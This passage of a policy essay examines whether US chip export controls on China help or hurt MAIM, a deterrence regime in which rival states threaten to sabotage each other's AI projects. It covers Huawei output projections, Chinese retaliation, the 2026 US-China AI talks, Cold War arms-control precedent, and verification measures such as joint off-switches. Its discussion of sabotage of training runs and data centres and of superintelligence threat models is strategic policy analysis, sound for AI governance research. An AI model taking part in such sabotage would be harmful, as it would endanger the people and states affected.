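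The result depends heavily on the assumption that domestic output under controls grows by 80% a year. At 60%, China's total supply wouldn't overtake its supply in the other case until year 10. Epoch AI's projections suggest that actual growth could be even slower for a while. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes in 2026 with foreign and slower memory. After that, growth could be very fast. Epoch AI's rough estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, assuming an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production.

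### When a delay is worth most

In the example, controls leave China with less computing power during the decisive years for AI if those years come before year 7, and with more if they come later. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore value the delay highly and worry less about the industry China might have in the 2030s.

Brookings used the same reasoning in its February 2026 case for looser controls, but assumed that AI progress had levelled off. Progress since then contradicts this. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. By Brookings' own reasoning, this progress favours keeping the controls.

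A delay in chips may not delay AI by the same amount. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. In theory, 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven weeks, and Huawei makes the equivalent of nearly 18 times that many H100s in a year. A project of this size could run entirely on chips that the United States has no record of.

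The controls still have some effect, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the shortage of computing power was why China trailed the United States in talent and applications as well as in models. According to Rhodium Group, a laboratory with few chips runs fewer experiments, so it has fewer chances to train its researchers, and the best ones leave for laboratories with more chips.

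## Hostility, cooperation and stable deterrence

The hostility route requires premise 4, that restriction deepens the hostility between the two governments, and premise 5, that MAIM is stable only if China cooperates. It doesn't depend on how many chips Huawei can make.

### What Beijing has said and done

Chinese officials complain nearly every time Washington tightens chip controls. On 17 November 2026, the day after the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips in overseas data centres, a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the spokesperson also promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi Jinping himself complained to Joe Biden by telephone in April 2024, saying that China would not sit back and watch if the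 United States was set on containing its high-tech development.

Beijing has retaliated too. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker. In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons. Less than a week later it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Its strongest measure, which closely resembled the American controls, came in October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China announced that even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence, and that it would review sales for advanced chips and military AI case by case.

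Chip controls explain only part of the rare-earth dispute, though. In April 2025, China announced licence requirements for several rare earths two days after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and on the same day as its own retaliatory tariff. This timing suggests that China was responding to the tariffs, although Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, presents the requirements as retaliation for chip controls.

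### Talks that went ahead anyway

The two governments nevertheless talked about AI more in 2026 than before. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought these could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed the agreement in *Urgent* (2026). By 11 November, Bessent said that work on a new round of dialogue had begun and that the two sides were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

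The new chip rule followed on 16 November, and China threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and hugging briefly. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

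China's commerce ministry had already combined protest with a call for cooperation in an October statement. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry condemned an American order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, then urged Washington to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism".

These agreements require little of either government. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The agreements do not provide for inspections of data centres. Beijing also does not accept that AI development should slow down. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that its foreign ministry objected when American AI companies called for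 a slowdown, and warned against "fear-mongering".

Other disputes could also disrupt the talks. The September discussion of AI took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), and the current trade truce expires on 10 January. So the events of 2026 are good evidence that chip controls don't prevent cooperation that requires small concessions, but much weaker evidence about cooperation that requires large ones. Nobody can observe what China would have agreed to without the controls.

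### Chips, tariffs and Taiwan

Beijing has mostly responded to chip controls with economic measures, and has reserved cuts to security talks for disputes over Taiwan. In August 2022, two months before the first of the current controls, it cancelled several military channels with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taipei. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The arms control talks were much closer to what MAIM requires than anything Beijing has broken off over chips.

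Chips may be becoming a larger part of the US-China dispute. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that tariffs dominated trade tensions in 2025 but that attention had since shifted to American export controls on semiconductors and Chinese controls on rare earths.

The resentment more likely stems from what the controls suggest about American intentions than from lost purchases, since Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could have had. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A Chinese planner who took him at his word would have reason to doubt any later assurance that Washington wasn't seeking dominance through AI.

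Premise 4 is therefore probably true, but the effect looks modest. The dispute over Taiwan would remain even if Washington dropped every chip control, and judging by the past, it is more likely than the controls to end security talks.

### What MAIM needs from China

Espionage and sabotage don't require a rival's cooperation. American spies can read a Chinese laboratory's messages, and American hackers can spoil a training run, even if the two governments aren't talking to each other.

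Several of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for keeping deterrence stable do need China's agreement:

- Inspections of data centres. AI systems might carry these out, reading the code on site and reporting only whether the project complies.
- Promises not to fortify data centres. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.
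- A joint off-switch, with which the governments could shut projects down together.

Agreed escalation steps also belong on this list, though less clearly. Washington can announce on its own what it would do at each step, but the announcement prevents accidents only if Beijing believes it.

Without inspections, a government has to judge from espionage alone whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so it may sabotage the wrong data centre. MAIM can exist without inspections, but it is cruder and more dangerous than it would be with them.

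Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS essay on MAIM, distinguishes MAIM as a description from MAIM as a goal. The description is a forecast that the threat of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The goal is for the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly and together while that threat remains, because this is the safest path they are likely to get. Delaney gives the forecast about a 25% chance, the product of a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

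Hostility may make the forecast more likely to come true, since one of Delaney's reasons for expecting sabotage is that China won't trust the United States with overwhelming power. But it also makes the goal harder to reach. Delaney argues that whether MAIM can last for years "depends crucially on verification", because a government that can't confirm its rival's compliance is under pressure to break out first. Premise 5 is mostly wrong about the forecast and mostly right about the goal, both of which Hendrycks and colleagues defend.

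Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this in their September 2025 reply to critics. They say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. But they think hostile governments can move from the minimal forms to the more stable ones, and call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". This kind of cooperation needs very little goodwill, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to prove that its project is harmless, and it may sign an agreement with a rival it distrusts if it can detect cheating and stop it by force.

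This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MAIM requires friendly relations, but it leaves a gap. Verification is supposed to make deterrence safe but also to result from it, so for a period the threats will exist without inspectors. Hostility would do the most damage during that period, because officials who expect the worst of a rival will read ambiguous intelligence that way.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss whether export controls could backfire, but they say AI projects are easy to disrupt partly because powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. If controls lead China to build its own supply chain, Washington will find it harder to stop a Chinese project by cutting off its chips. It would have to use sabotage instead, perhaps against a chip factory, which is more dangerous than refusing a licence.

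### The Cold War embargo

For about four decades, the West withheld technology from the Soviet Union while the superpowers negotiated over nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep advanced computers, machine tools and other militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and maintained it until 1994. During that time, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline (1963), signed the ABM Treaty (1972) and abolished a class of missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987), which let each side inspect the other's sites.

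Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, even though a breach of export controls had angered Congress earlier that year. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. When Americans learned of the sale, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol.

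So a technology embargo doesn't rule out arms control, or even intrusive inspections. This refutes the claim that China could never cooperate while the controls remain. But CoCom made Soviet computers worse without stopping the Soviet Union from building warheads and missiles, and by 1972 the Soviet arsenal roughly matched the American one. The two sides limited weapons that both already had. Chip controls withhold the main ingredient of the capability that an AI agreement would limit, so China would be behind when it negotiated and might suspect that the agreement was meant to keep it behind.

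Verification was also easier for missiles than it would be for AI. Satellites could count missile silos, so the 1972 agreements needed no inspectors, but satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. Inspectors arrived only after Gorbachev had begun to improve relations, which suggests that hostility does matter for the kind of verification that AI would need. The Cold War governments also had 23 years between the founding of CoCom and the ABM Treaty, and anyone who expects superintelligence soon can't assume there will be that much time.

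### If denial works

Supporters of denying China chips face a problem whether the policy fails or works. If it fails, China will have its own chips, which the United States can neither track nor withhold. If it works, China will fall far behind, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". By their reasoning, successful denial would give China a motive for sabotage.

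They are writing about capabilities, though, and a large gap in chips hasn't so far produced an equally large gap in models. Hendrycks and Khoja cite critics who put the two countries only months apart in AI. They don't dispute the estimate, but they expect automated AI research to widen the gap. Once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers a country has depends on how many copies of a model its chips can run. A country with twenty times the computing power could run about twenty times as many copies, even if its rival had stolen the same model. Successful denial could therefore look harmless for years and then suddenly become alarming.

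A defender can reply that a country deters its rival more effectively when it is behind and afraid. One reason Delaney gives for why China might not bother with sabotage is its confidence that it could quickly copy American advances. Export controls weaken that confidence, so China has more reason to threaten American projects, and the threat may restrain Washington.

That is true, but a frightened government may also attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. China has a far stronger programme than Russia and still has both options. The reply works as long as China keeps them, so Washington would have to leave its own AI projects exposed to disruption and theft while it held back China's. An American government determined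 enough to hold back China's projects may not be willing to leave its own exposed.

Denial also makes deterrence lopsided. A country with few advanced data centres loses less in an exchange of sabotage than a country with many, so the better the controls work, the less Beijing would fear American retaliation in kind.

### Trading the controls away

Washington could also relax the controls in return for verification, which would turn a source of hostility into a reason for China to cooperate. The two governments made a broadly similar trade in their truce of late 2025, when the United States suspended its new ownership rule and China suspended its October rare-earth rules. But both measures were only weeks old, and the deal did not involve restraint in AI.

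In September 2026, Washington sought an AI agreement with China but passed up the chance to bargain over export controls in the same meetings. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the New York talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

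Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that China would concede much in exchange for looser controls. It argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers get around the controls and developers such as DeepSeek get more out of the hardware they have. It adds that countries gain by spreading AI through their economies as well as by training the best model. Despite its title, the article doesn't discuss exchanging controls for an AI agreement, but its argument implies that a government that can manage without American chips has little reason to admit inspectors to get them.

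This is partly right. China's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that Beijing doesn't place much value on permission to buy it. But DeepSeek's founder reportedly blames a shortage of computing power for China's position, so some form of relief must be valuable. Relief from the equipment controls would probably be the most valuable because it would help China make good chips for itself, which is also why Washington would find it the hardest concession to make. In exchange for inspections, Washington would be speeding up production of the chips it can't track, so the deal would make sense only if the inspections covered those chips.

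China would also have to believe that the relief would last. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and a concession that the next president can withdraw is a poor exchange for access to data centres. Congress could make the bargain even harder by passing the AI OVERWATCH Act, since a president can't easily trade away a ban written into law. The controls also lose bargaining value as Chinese chips improve, so a government that plans to trade them shouldn't wait too long.

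### Restraint without the threat of sabotage

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, a promise by rivals not to attack each other's AI progress, relies on restraint and reassurance, so it requires more trust than MAIM. A government that gives up sabotage has to believe that its rival won't use a lead in AI to dominate it.

Hostility over chips would therefore harm Mazarr's plan more than MAIM. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether withholding chips to slow Chinese AI is already an attack on its progress, and an American negotiator would find it awkward to say no. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt to development without a way to detect and stop violations, and rivals might distrust a promise not to attack for similar reasons.

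Yet the agreements of 2026 look more like Mazarr's reassurance than like MAIM. The two governments agreed on an incident channel and promised to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither measure involves threats or verification. The governments reached both agreements while the chip controls were in force, and without settling anything about chips.
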